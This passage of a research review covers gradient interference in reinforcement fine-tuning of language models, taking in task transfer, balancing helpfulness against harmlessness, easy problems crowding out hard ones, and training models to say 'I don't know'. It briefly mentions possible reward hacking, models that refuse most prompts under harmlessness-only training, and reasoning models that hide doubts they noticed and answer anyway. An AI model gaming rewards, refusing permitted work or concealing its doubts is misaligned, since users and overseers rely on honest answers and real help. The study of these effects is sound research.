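| GRPO, staged | 86.6% | 49.3% | 43.0% | 17.3% |

Staged GRPO improved every skill, though the gains in programming were within the margin of error, while staged supervised training damaged them all, logic most. When Zhu and colleagues trained on one task at a time with GRPO, accuracy on the other three also rose in ten of twelve cases, stayed the same in one and fell by 0.4 points in another. Supervised training on science, by contrast, lowered accuracy on logic from 31% to 10%.

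They then compared how each kind of training had changed the weights. The total change had an average length of about 0.03 under GRPO and 7.4 under supervised training. The cosine between the changes for different tasks averaged around 0.00001 under GRPO and 0.1 or more under supervised training. Two random directions in a space of 1.5 billion dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.00003, so the GRPO changes were about as unrelated as random directions.

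#### The argument from zero-sum advantages

Zhu and colleagues explain this with the fact that GRPO's advantages add up to zero within a group. Write S_k for the gradient of log π for answer k, and split it into the group's average S̄ and a remainder δ_k. The group's update is then

(1/G) Σ A_k S_k = S̄ · (1/G) Σ A_k + (1/G) Σ A_k δ_k = (1/G) Σ A_k δ_k

In GRPO, any gradient component shared by all the answers to a question cancels out. Suppose two answers to a mathematics problem have gradients (10, 1, 0) and (10, −1, 0), two answers to a science question have gradients (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1), and only the first answer in each pair is right. Supervised training on the right answers follows (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), whose cosine is 0.99. GRPO follows (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are perpendicular.

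The cancellation is real but explains less than it seems to. In this example, the shared part makes the two supervised gradients agree, so removing it removes helpful transfer between the tasks as well as interference. The argument also needs the remainders from different tasks to be independent, which Zhu and colleagues assume rather than prove. Their upper bound on interference, the product of the typical sizes of the two tasks' remainders, shrinks when answers to the same prompt are similar, but so do the updates each task learns from.

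For abstention, the assumption is doubtful. A successful attempt earns more than "I don't know" on a mathematics problem, but "I don't know" earns more than an attempt on an unanswerable question. If both groups contain attempts and abstentions, the two updates push the model's general tendency to answer in opposite directions, and the zero-sum property does not remove this conflict. The bandit model's cosine of −1/2 remains for the same reason.

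#### How far the result extends

Zhu and colleagues repeated the small low-rank experiment with all weights trainable, in the same model and in a 7B one, and staged GRPO again improved on the starting model's accuracy in every test. They also trained a separate copy of the model on each task and added up the weight changes. The combined model kept about 94% of the separate models' accuracy at 1.5B and 95% at 7B, compared with 65% and 67% for supervised training. If the tasks had been competing for the same weights, adding the changes together should have reduced accuracy much more.

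Some pairs of tasks interfered with each other more. Zhu and colleagues trained another copy on logic games such as Sudoku and mazes and merged it with the mathematics model. Performance fell by 4.0% on mathematics and 6.0% on the games, and merging the games model with the programming model caused similar losses. Interference also rose with the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are. More varied answers improved the mathematics model on its own, but the merged model got worse above a temperature of about 0.65. This is a problem for rare behaviours, because more varied sampling is one way to make them appear.

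The near-zero cosines are based on less evidence than the accuracy results, since they come from the 1.5B model with low-rank updates. A cosine computed over all the weights can also hide conflicts in the few that matter most. Ding and colleagues found harm between domains whose gradients were nearly perpendicular. They also computed separate cosines for the attention and feed-forward modules in each layer, and found conflict in some modules and synergy in others, which can cancel out in an overall average.

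All four main tasks also reward correct answers to answerable questions and never reward the model for declining to answer. The experiments therefore could not have revealed the conflict that matters most for abstention or refusal.

Staged GRPO beat mixed GRPO on all four tasks, which does fit the starvation hypothesis. With all weights trainable, staged GRPO still had the larger average gain, at 10.2 points against 8.9 in the 1.5B model and 7.5 against 5.6 in the 7B model. Zhu and colleagues, citing Wu and colleagues, suggest that gradient imbalance may be one reason, but they did not test this. The explanation is plausible because a task that trains alone can't be outweighed by others. But mixed training still raised all four skills above their starting level, so any imbalance at most slowed their improvement.

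### Helpfulness and safety

In *ORPG*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured separate gradients for helpfulness and safety. They trained a 4B Qwen model for 100 steps on ordinary instructions, scored every answer with one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and computed each reward's gradient over all the model's weights.

When the gradients for helpfulness and harmlessness were simply added, they never conflicted. Their average cosine fell from 0.69 in the first third of training to 0.62 in the second and 0.52 in the last, so they pointed in broadly the same direction, but less so as training went on.

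Their method, ORPG, handles the two cases separately. If the gradients conflict, it applies PCGrad's projection. If they are compatible, it reduces the difference in length between them. It first builds a reference in which each gradient's length is replaced by its square root, so that a ratio of 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1. It then mixes a little of this reference into the plain sum, with a weight of 0.25 times the cosine, and restores the sum's original length. With a cosine of 0.6, a 9 to 1 ratio falls to about 7 to 1. Fang and colleagues tested each part separately, using average scores over three sets of prompts:

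| Combining rule | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 5.19 | 6.70 |
| Projection of conflicts only | 5.21 | 6.71 |
| Coordination of compatible gradients only | 5.56 | 6.86 |
| Both (ORPG) | 5.59 | 6.90 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from coordinating compatible gradients. No conflicts occurred in the runs with projection alone, so the projection never acted, and the small difference between the first two rows must be chance. Conflicts appeared only in the runs that coordinated compatible gradients, and only late in training. By the last third of the ORPG runs, the average cosine had fallen to 0.27 and 19% of updates involved a conflict. Those runs had also reached higher rewards on both goals, so the model may have been getting closer to the Pareto front, where it is harder to improve both goals at once.

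This suggests that imbalance is the bigger problem, but some of the gain could be reward hacking, because the same reward models guided the training and scored the final answers. The training prompts were also mostly harmless, and a good answer to a harmless prompt is usually both helpful and safe. The cosines could be much lower for harmful requests, where a helpful answer may be the unsafe one.

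ORPG's coordination would also do little for the tasks that Zhu and colleagues studied. Its adjustment is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so it is zero when they are perpendicular. ORPG would leave the pair (10, 0) and (0, 1) unchanged, as PCGrad does.

In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues rewarded mathematics answers for being correct and for being short. They gave correctness priority, so when the two gradients conflicted, ORPG kept the correctness gradient whole and projected only the length gradient. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full method and 65.5% without the projection. Removing the coordination instead lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points. Projection therefore mattered more than coordination here, but only when combined with it. On its own, projection added just 0.1 points to the plain sum's 66.0%.

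The same one-sided rule could protect a safety behaviour. If abstention had priority in the earlier example, its gradient would stay at (−1, 1) and the mathematics gradient would become (5, 5). Their sum, (4, 6), raises abstention in proportion to 2 and mathematics in proportion to 40. The rule prevents the mathematics gradient from reducing abstention's progress, but it can't create an abstention gradient in batches where the model never abstains.

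Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, trained a 7B Mistral model on prompts from a safety dataset, where helpfulness and harmlessness are more likely to conflict. Training on helpfulness alone raised the helpfulness score from 2.3 to 9.5 and lowered the harmlessness score from 1.8 to −11.8. Training on harmlessness alone did the reverse, because the model refused most prompts. Rewarding one goal can therefore sharply lower performance on another that isn't rewarded.

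Balancing the gradients helped both goals when both rewards were present. Li and colleagues started from an older method that looks for the shortest weighted average of the gradients, which improves all goals at the same rate but lets the smallest gradient dominate. Harmlessness rose from 5.9 to 7.9 and helpfulness from 7.3 to 7.5 when they scaled every gradient to the same length before averaging. A related version of their method usually did better than an ordinary weighted sum of rewards when the two goals had similar weights, and slightly worse when one goal had most of the weight. They computed gradients only for the last layer and did not report how often the gradients conflicted.

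### Premise 3 for a rare behaviour

Premise 3 is that strong skills both push rare behaviours down and outweigh them. There is little evidence from reasoning tasks for the first claim, and in Fang and colleagues' experiment helpfulness and harmlessness mostly reinforced each other. The second claim is better supported. Gradients do differ several-fold in length, and evening out their lengths improved both helpfulness and harmlessness.

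Rarity could make both effects stronger than they appear in these experiments. In the earlier batch of 256 prompts, a prompt for the common skill produced an update about 16 times as large as a prompt for the rare behaviour, and there were nine times as many common-skill prompts. If each task's updates all pointed the same way, the common skill's total gradient would be about 140 times as long as the rare behaviour's. A cosine of −0.007 between the two gradients would then be enough to push the rare behaviour down. In practice, updates from different common-skill prompts partly cancel, so the ratio is lower and the gradients would have to conflict more to have this effect.

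Zhu and colleagues compared sampled gradients from different reasoning tasks and found cosines of around 0.001 in magnitude, too small to reach even that threshold. The cosine between abstention and mathematics could easily reach it if both involve a general tendency to answer, but none of these experiments measured it. Premise 3 is therefore plausible for behaviours that are very rare and directly opposed to a common skill, but doubtful for skills that are only trained in the same batch.

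## Whether easy problems crowd out hard ones in reasoning experiments

Zhu and colleagues found little interference between reasoning tasks, but their model could solve at least 15% of the problems in each task before training. Starvation is more likely when a batch also contains problems the model almost never solves. Several groups have tested this with mathematics problems, where a right answer earns the same reward whether the problem is easy or hard.

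Most of them measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer is right with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves a problem, and pass@k with a large k measures whether it can find a right answer at all. A problem that a model solves 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92%.

### Mixing easy and hard problems

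Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, call a problem hard for a model if its pass@k is close to zero even when k is large. They selected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed in all 128 attempts. Each attempt could run to 32,000 tokens, because a shorter limit can make a problem look hard when the model has only run out of tokens. In a fresh evaluation, 0.6% of the model's attempts at these problems succeeded, so it could solve some of them, though very rarely.

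They then trained the model with GRPO on 256 hard problems, either alone or mixed with easy ones that it already solved about 30% of the time. In some runs, they also gave the model guidance, in the form of the opening lines of a human solution:

| Training problems | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| Hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% |
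| Hard, 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% |
| Hard, 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% |
| Hard with guidance | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% |
| Hard with guidance, 256 easy | 14.3% | 38.9% | 58.8% |
| Hard with guidance, 1,000 easy | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% |

Without guidance, adding 1,000 easy problems cut pass@1 on the hard ones from 13.6% to 2.2%, although a right answer to a hard problem still earned the full reward. Pass@1 on the hard problems still rose above its starting level, so the easy problems slowed progress without stopping it. A developer who tracked only AIME, a competition of medium difficulty for this model, would have missed this slowdown, because AIME scores rose as more easy problems were added.

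Dilution could explain part of the drop. In a batch of fixed size, adding 256 easy problems halves the number of attempts at the hard ones. But dilution alone should delay progress. Qu and colleagues instead saw the mixed run gain faster at first, then level off below the run with only hard problems. When they used easier problems, which the model solved about 60% of the time, it learned to solve even fewer of the hard ones.

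A smaller experiment separates dilution from interference more cleanly. Qu and colleagues trained the model on one hard problem and one easy one. They compared two easy problems that the model solved about equally often at the start, one with text similar to the hard problem's and one with very different text. With the unrelated problem, the model soon mastered the easy task but took far longer to learn the hard one than when it trained on the hard one alone. The effect of the related problem is less clear, because the main text describes a slight speed-up while the plot's caption describes much slower learning than with the hard problem alone. In both accounts, the related problem did less harm than the unrelated one. The two easy problems took the same share of the training, so dilution cannot explain the difference. Qu and colleagues attribute it to ray interference, but they used only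 one hard problem, so the result could be specific to that problem.

### More varied answers and a different objective

Qu and colleagues tried to help a model find right answers to hard problems by making its answers more varied. They used an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over more possible next tokens. The share of hard problems it could solve within eight attempts stayed close to that of ordinary training, while its text became uncontrollably random early on and never recovered.

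Relaxing the clipping of updates that make an answer more likely, as DAPO does, also made the model's output more random without helping it solve more problems. Qu and colleagues explain that a single gradient step is too small to make a rare right answer likely, but large enough to take probability away from tokens the model was confident about. Words such as "Wait" and "maybe", which can lead in many directions, gain a disproportionate share of that probability. After many such steps, the model explores more or less at random.

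They also tried optimising pass@k directly. This objective gives a wrong answer some credit when another answer in its group is right, which reduces the incentive to settle on one approach. If one of eight answers is right and k = 4, their formula gives each wrong answer 43% of the right answer's credit. With k = 8, all eight get the same credit, so the group provides no training signal. The objective therefore weakens the update from exactly the groups in which the model first solves a hard problem. In their experiments, models trained with larger k solved fewer hard problems.

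### Showing the model part of a solution

Guiding the model with the opening of a human solution did work. For each hard problem, Qu and colleagues cut a human solution at several evenly spaced points and chose the shortest opening from which the untrained model could reach the right answer at least once. If none worked, they used a random opening shorter than about a quarter of the solution. Only half of the hard prompts in training included such an opening, with an instruction to continue from it. The model wrote every continuation itself, so training remained on-policy and did not require it to imitate the human text.

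With guidance, adding 1,000 easy problems lowered pass@1 on the unguided hard problems only from 15.5% to 14.0%. The starvation hypothesis predicts such a small drop, because easy problems should interfere little with learning hard ones once the model earns rewards on the hard ones often enough.

The improvement carried over to prompts without guidance. Qu and colleagues suggest this is because reasoning models often go back over earlier steps, so a model that starts from the human-written opening also practises from positions it could have reached alone. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to the opening. It then solved more of the guided problems but fewer of the unguided ones.

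Imitation was a poor substitute. Supervised fine-tuning on the full human solutions brought pass@1 on the hard problems to only 2.0%, and fine-tuning on the openings plus the model's own successful continuations brought it to 5.1%. Reinforcement after the second kind of fine-tuning hardly helped, because the model's answers had become too uniform. A failed reinforcement run after imitation is therefore weak evidence against starvation.

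### Losing right answers that the model once had

In POPE's mixed runs, the hard problems improved slowly. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, report that reinforcement can also make rare right answers rarer than they were at the start. Their measure of interference begins with the effect of one update. If the model trains on answer y to problem x, the log-probability of answer y′ to another problem x′ changes by about

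η · A(x, y) · [∇ log π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y′ | x′)]

where η is the learning rate and the bracket is the dot product of the two gradients. Computing that product for every pair would cost too much, so they observed the change itself. They sampled four answers to each training problem from the starting model, kept them fixed, and tracked how the trained model's log-probability of the correct ones changed. A negative average is their sign of harmful interference.

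This average fell during training. Pass@1 over four mathematics tests rose steadily, but pass@256 dropped below its starting level after about 300 steps and kept falling. Nguyen and colleagues compared pairs of checkpoints and found that pairs with more negative interference tended to have larger drops in pass@128.

However, the measure does not isolate competition between problems. The probabilities of all answers to a problem sum to one, so if a model becomes very likely to use one correct method, its old solutions by other methods become less likely. The average would then be negative even if the model solved every problem more often than before.

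Their comparison of individual problems is more relevant to the question. The problems that the model solved more often after training were mostly ones where it had already assigned the correct answer a high probability, while those it solved less often were ones where it had assigned the correct answer a low probability. Nguyen and colleagues call this pattern winner-take-all, after the regions of the bandit model where only one skill improves.

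Training on one set of problems can make a model abandon a method that works better on another. The Qwen2.5-Math models, for example, can solve a problem either by writing code or by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language was initially more accurate on the training problems, and training gradually made the models abandon code. But code had been more accurate on Minerva, a test of quantitative science questions.

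The usual safeguards did little to prevent these losses. Clipping limits how far the model moves on answers in the current batch, but Nguyen and colleagues found ever larger shifts on answers outside it. The standard KL penalty averages over the model's current answers, so a solution that the model has stopped producing has little effect on it.

Their remedy, SELF, makes two changes. It trains only on problems for which the model's greedy answer, formed by choosing the most likely token at each step, is wrong. It also reverses the direction of the KL penalty, so that the average runs over answers from the starting model and the penalty grows when the trained model stops giving them probability. The results on Minerva, given as pass@1 / pass@256, were:

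| Model | Before training | GRPO | SELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16.8% / 70.7% | 24.0% / 65.1% | 23.1% / 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 11.6% / 66.9% | 29.4% / 60.7% | 30.4% / 71.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 8.3% / 49.3% | 15.8% / 50.7% | 17.0% / 57.4% |

Across the three models and four tests, GRPO ended below the starting model at large k in 10 of 12 cases, while SELF did so in only 3. It is unclear from this comparison which of the two changes mattered more.

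Models earned no reward on the test problems during training, so their declining performance on those problems is a form of forgetting. POPE tests starvation more directly because its model could earn rewards on the hard problems throughout training.

### Problems that stay unsolved despite rewards

A model can fail to improve on a hard problem for reasons other than rare rewards. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, studied problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. They called a problem unlearnable if the model produced at least one right answer during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time at the end. To reduce noise, they counted only problems that met this definition in all three runs.

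In three models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, 17% to 30% of the hard problems were unlearnable. The models learned a similar share, 14% to 32%. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, since a problem whose success rate rose from 1% to 9% would count as unlearnable, but the learned and unlearnable problems also had clearly different learning curves.

If these problems were starved, more right answers should have helped. Chen and colleagues tested this in several ways on a 0.5B Qwen model:

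- They gave every problem one right and seven wrong answers per update, reusing earlier right answers where necessary. The learnable problems improved more slowly than before, but the unlearnable ones still lagged behind.
- They trained on the unlearnable problems alone, with 64 answers per problem, and rewards did not rise meaningfully.
- They fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers from a 7B model, 200 of them to unlearnable problems. The other problems improved and the unlearnable ones resisted.

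Relaxing the clipping and removing the KL penalty made no difference either. These results fit Chakma and colleagues' finding that a lack of usable updates only partly explains slow learning.

Reinforcing a correct answer teaches the model little that it can reuse if the reasoning behind the answer is wrong, which may be why some problems are unlearnable. When GPT-5-mini graded the reasoning behind correct answers, it gave lower scores on unlearnable problems than on learnable ones. In one example, the model found the correct volume of a region, 32, after describing the region as a square with corners at negative coordinates, which the problem had ruled out.

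The gradients of these answers were also unlike those of other training problems, so progress on the other problems transferred poorly. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 write similar problems and break the originals into subproblems. The model learned the subproblems well but still could not solve the originals. Two Llama models with 20 billion tokens of extra mathematical training before reinforcement learning had more similar gradients across problems, but the comparison did not cover whether they learned the hard ones.

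Chen and colleagues also looked for interference and found little. On unlearnable problems, the gradients of right and wrong answers stayed similar throughout training, which they took to mean that the two were not cancelling. That conclusion holds only if the gradients already include the sign of the advantage. GRPO adds the gradients of right answers and subtracts those of wrong ones, so if the comparison left out the signs, similar gradients would mean most of the update cancels.

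### Whether training widens or narrows what a model can solve

Some researchers have taken the fall in pass@256 as evidence that reinforcement teaches a model nothing new. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) counts gains and losses separately and finds both. On three test sets, a 7B Qwen model initially failed all 256 attempts at 265 problems and solved the other 711 at least once. After 20 passes through the training data, it could solve 38 of the 265 but could no longer solve 152 of the 711.

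Chance accounts for some of these changes. If a model attempts a problem 256 times before training and 256 times after, solves it only once, and has not changed in ability, that success is equally likely to come before or after training. Chance becomes an unlikely explanation when a problem has five or more right answers. Only 3 of the 38 newly solved problems reached that level after training, while 32 of the 152 lost problems had reached it before. The losses are therefore much better established than the gains.

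The overtraining study attributes the losses to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If one of eight sampled answers to a problem is right, the estimated success rate is 12.5%, and pass@256 is already almost 100%. More training on that problem can make the model more reliable, but it also concentrates probability on the solutions the model already produces most often. During training, the share of problems with seven or eight right answers out of eight rose from 16% to 64%. Between the fifth and twentieth training passes, average pass@1 on two of the test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

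When the researchers updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 on the harder tests rose above its starting level. These problems could still contribute to training because every wrong answer was penalised, whereas standard GRPO would have skipped them. Eight failures don't prove that a problem is beyond the model, though. If the model's pass@256 on a problem is 99%, it will still fail eight times in a row 87% of the time.

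Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* that narrowing and widening happen at different stages of training. Their simplest example, which resembles Mei and Osband's, has a common answer that earns a moderate reward, a rare one that earns more, and a common one that earns nothing. At first the moderately rewarded answer becomes more likely, while the rare one's probability hardly changes. Once the moderately rewarded answer dominates, the average reward is close to what that answer earns. If the model then samples the rare answer, that answer scores above average and starts to replace the dominant one.

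The second stage depends on the rare answer earning more than the common one. If every correct answer earns a reward of 1, an unusual correct solution has no advantage over a familiar one, so longer training would not bring it back. Longer training could still help where the familiar answer is usually wrong.

Two experiments with the same 7B model and training set gave somewhat different results. Yao and colleagues found that GRPO left pass@256 on AIME 2025 unchanged at 46.7%, while in the overtraining study it fell from 53.3% to 46.7%. AIME has only 30 problems, so that fall is two problems, the same as the gap between the two studies' starting scores. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, Yao and colleagues found a clearer drop, from 100% to 90.6%. The drop disappeared when they updated the model only on answers with negative advantages, though this lowered pass@1 slightly,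 from 40.1% to 38.5%.

Both accounts can be right about different lengths of training. But in the overtraining study, new problems became solvable mainly early on, while problems the model could no longer solve accumulated. This is the reverse of the order Yao and colleagues propose. If a later stage of widening exists, 20 passes through 7,500 problems were not enough to reach it.

In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) predicts that the problems a model loses the ability to solve during training will mainly be those the starting model solves between about 0.2% and 10% of the time. Below that range there is little to lose, and above it right answers appear often enough for training to reinforce them. Within the range, most groups of eight answers are all wrong, so little counteracts the updates from other problems. Experiments with a 7B Qwen model agreed with the prediction.

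Zhou protects these problems by replacing the reward with a pull toward the starting model's answers whenever the starting model fails all eight attempts. This improved both pass@1 and performance at large k over three runs. The method only preserves rare right answers. SELF aims to make them more common, so it takes the seemingly contradictory approach of concentrating training on hard problems, while its reversed penalty protects the rest.

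The studies agree that a model trained mainly on problems it can already solve tends to stop giving some of the correct answers it used to give only rarely. They disagree on whether longer training would recover those answers, and Chen and colleagues show that for some problems, having correct answers available would not be enough.

### How far this carries over to safety behaviours

None of these experiments involved a safety behaviour, and the obstacle to learning to abstain is probably different from the obstacle to learning to solve hard problems. If a proof needs 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, the whole proof succeeds about 1% of the time, and no single change will fix it. Saying "I don't know" takes one decision and a few words. A model that almost never says it unprompted may say it often when the prompt invites it, so a developer can get rewarded examples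 without needing people to solve each question.

Abstentions also resemble each other. The same few words are right for thousands of unanswerable questions, so each rewarded example should help with many others. By contrast, what the model learns from other examples hardly applies to unlearnable mathematics problems. For both reasons, a low initial rate of abstention should be easier to raise than the success rate on POPE's hard problems was.

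The same resemblance makes abstention easier to suppress. A model is never rewarded on an easy mathematics problem for failing a hard one, so any harm is a side effect of shared parameters. But training on answerable questions directly discourages the words a model should use for unanswerable ones. POPE's results therefore probably overstate how hard it is to find the first rewarded abstentions, and understate how strongly the rest of the batch can suppress them.

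Knowing when to abstain is harder than abstaining. A model might say "I don't know" to every question that mentions an unfamiliar name. A simple checker would reward it whenever the question happened to be unanswerable, much as a maths checker would reward a correct number reached by faulty reasoning. More such rewards would not teach the model to recognise the limits of its knowledge. Refusal and calibrated confidence depend on similar judgements.

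The findings about pass@256 matter less for safety. In mathematics, a program can check 256 attempts and keep the correct one, so a rare success is useful. A person who asks a question usually sees only one answer, so an abstention that appears once in 256 attempts doesn't help them. With harmful requests, varied answers are dangerous because an attacker can keep trying. A model that refuses 99% of the time has a 92% chance of giving at least one harmful answer in 256 independent attempts. If reinforcement makes a model's answers more uniform, it improves safety when the model already refuses most harmful requests, but reduces it when refusals are rare and training makes them rarer.

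## Saying "I don't know" after reinforcement fine-tuning

Abstention is a more direct test of the starvation hypothesis than hard mathematics, because it is one of the behaviours the hypothesis covers. Researchers have trained models with and without a reward for abstaining, and two groups have also varied how often the model abstained before that reward took effect.

### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, built SUM, a set of unanswerable problems, by having OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite competition mathematics problems. The model deleted a key fact or made it vague, added an impossible condition, asked about something not in the problem, or removed the question. In one example, a number is missing from a list of consecutive integers, and the rewrite omits the number the list starts from. Two of the researchers checked a sample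 of the rewrites and judged 87% of them unanswerable.

The researchers then trained four models with PPO for 200 steps on ordinary, answerable problems. Every prompt ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. On UMWP, a separate set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30% of the time before training and 8% after. Abstention fell in all four models, and in nine of the twelve combinations of model and test it ended at 2% or less.

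Starvation cannot explain this drop, because abstaining never scored better than a wrong answer. The initial abstention rate of 30% was also high enough for training to have easily reinforced abstaining if it had been rewarded.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most benchmarks also give "I don't know" no more credit than an error, so a model that guesses when unsure scores higher than one that admits it. They conclude that developers should change how the main benchmarks are scored, because adding a few separate hallucination tests would leave the incentive to guess in place.

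The obvious change is to penalise errors. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. An answer with probability p of being right is then worth p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if

p > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 3, the break-even confidence is 75%. A model that is 60% sure would average −0.6 by answering and should abstain, while one that is 80% sure would average +0.2. In a talk on *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a co-author proposed choosing the penalty to match a target confidence, which could change with the context. A target of 90% needs a penalty of 9.

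### Mixing in unanswerable problems

Shi and colleagues also replaced some of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned the reward. This is closer to a test of starvation, because abstention now earns as much as a correct solution. The results below compare training on answerable problems alone with training on a mixture that was 10% unanswerable:

| Model | UMWP | SUM | SelfAware (factual questions) |
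|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% |

Three of the models learned to abstain even though 90% of their training problems rewarded only solutions. They had failed to abstain mainly because abstaining wasn't rewarded, and adding the reward fixed this within 200 steps. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B barely changed on the mathematical tests, but its average abstention rate over the three tests reached about 90% when 30% of its training problems were unanswerable, and about 95% when half were.

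The bandit model predicts a jump of this kind. If a fraction w of the prompts are unanswerable, progress on abstention is multiplied by w and interference from answering by 1 − w. The initial abstention rate needed for abstention to rise is then roughly proportional to (1 − w)/w, which is 9 at a 10% share, 2.3 at 30% and 1 at 50%. Raising the share from 10% to 30% therefore cuts the required initial rate to about a quarter, so the same model could be below the threshold at 10% and above it at 30%.

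The sample counts are also small enough for starvation to be plausible. Each step used 1,024 problems with one answer each, so a run in which 10% of the problems were unanswerable contained about 20,000 answers to them. If the model abstained on one in a thousand of these, the whole run would have contained only about 20 rewarded abstentions. Each could still have produced an update, because PPO doesn't compare answers within a group.

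When only 1% of the training problems were unanswerable, even Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate on unanswerable problems stayed at roughly 10% to 20%. At that rate, its run would have contained a few hundred rewarded abstentions and about 200,000 responses to answerable problems, where abstaining earned nothing. The model was rewarded for abstaining but did not abstain more often, which fits the definition of starvation, though a longer run might have shown that it was only improving slowly.

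Learning speed also fits the hypothesis. When at least 10% of problems were unanswerable, the two instruction-tuned models often levelled off at a high abstention rate within 50 steps. Qwen2.5-7B, which had no instruction tuning, took 100 to 150 steps. Shi and colleagues describe the starting abstention rates, which ranged from 0% to 20%, as similar, but the difference between 1% and 20% is large for on-policy learning. Instruction tuning may have helped simply by making the models more likely to follow the instruction to say "I don't know".

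Several other explanations for the result with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B remain open:

- It was the only small model. Size can't be an absolute limit, since the model did learn to abstain at a 30% share, but it may slow learning.
- It was also the only model specialised in mathematics, and most of the mathematics it had seen presumably had answers.
- It might have learned at a 10% share with more than 200 steps. Its answers also had a limit of 3,000 tokens, compared with 8,000 for the others.
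- The checker accepted only the exact phrase "I don't know" in a box. A model that wrote "this cannot be determined" earned nothing, so its rate of rewarded abstention could have been low even if it often noticed the flaw.

The success of the other three models may also not generalise beyond this prompt, which ended by inviting the model to say it didn't know. People rarely end a question that way, and without the invitation the initial rates would probably have been lower.

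#### What abstention cost

At a 10% share, accuracy on four of the five answerable tests fell by at most 5 points, and in some cases it didn't fall at all. On the fifth test, AMC23, it fell by 3 to 10 points, but that test has only 40 problems. The largest drop, from 57% to 47%, was in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had hardly learned to abstain, so abstention is unlikely to be the cause.

When 50% of the training problems were unanswerable, average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% in Llama, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed between 50% and 53%. Some of this loss may come from training on half as many answerable problems. The accuracy figures also don't separate wrong answers from needless abstentions, so they can't show how much of the loss was excessive caution.

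The test on SelfAware contained only unanswerable questions, such as where all aliens are located, so a model that said "I don't know" to every factual question would score 100%. We should therefore be cautious about taking the scores, as Shi and colleagues do, as evidence that models trained on flawed mathematics problems learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge.

### Models that notice the flaw and answer anyway

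*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions had no known answer, and others rested on a false premise, lacked a necessary detail or depended on personal opinion. Any response that avoided a definite answer, such as one pointing out what was missing, counted as an abstention. Larger Llama models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones.

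Two reasoning models, s1.1-32B and a 70B Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they came from. They also abstained less on the mathematics and science questions that reasoning training is meant to help with. Like the safety tax on s1.1-32B, this drop followed supervised training on reasoning examples, so it is not direct evidence about reinforcement fine-tuning.

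Their test of Tülu 3 does isolate the effect of reinforcement, because the model's developers released a checkpoint after every training stage. Abstention improved on most kinds of question during supervised and preference training, then got worse during reinforcement training, which rewarded verifiably correct answers. On questions with missing context, abstention fell most sharply earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. A developer who compared only the first and last checkpoints could easily blame the wrong stage.

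When Kirichenko and colleagues read the models' reasoning, they often found doubts that did not appear in the final answer. Letting s1.1-32B reason for more tokens raised its accuracy but did not improve its abstention, which got worse on UMWP. A system prompt describing when not to answer helped both ordinary and reasoning models abstain.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined this gap more closely in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*. They gave five reasoning models problems from SUM and interrupted them partway through. In more than half of the cases where a model had kept reasoning until it ran out of tokens, it abstained at at least one interruption. They also trained linear classifiers on the models' activations to tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones. By the end of the reasoning, most classifiers were more than 80% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

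A classifier might be picking up traces of o3-mini's rewriting, so 80% accuracy doesn't prove that the model understands the flaw. Even so, when a classifier flagged a problem as unanswerable, Liu and colleagues prompted the model to consider abstaining. For a 7B DeepSeek model, this raised abstention on SUM from 21% to 74%, while accuracy on answerable problems fell only from 69.7% to 67.3%. The model's weights didn't change, so a model can have the ability to abstain even if it rarely does.

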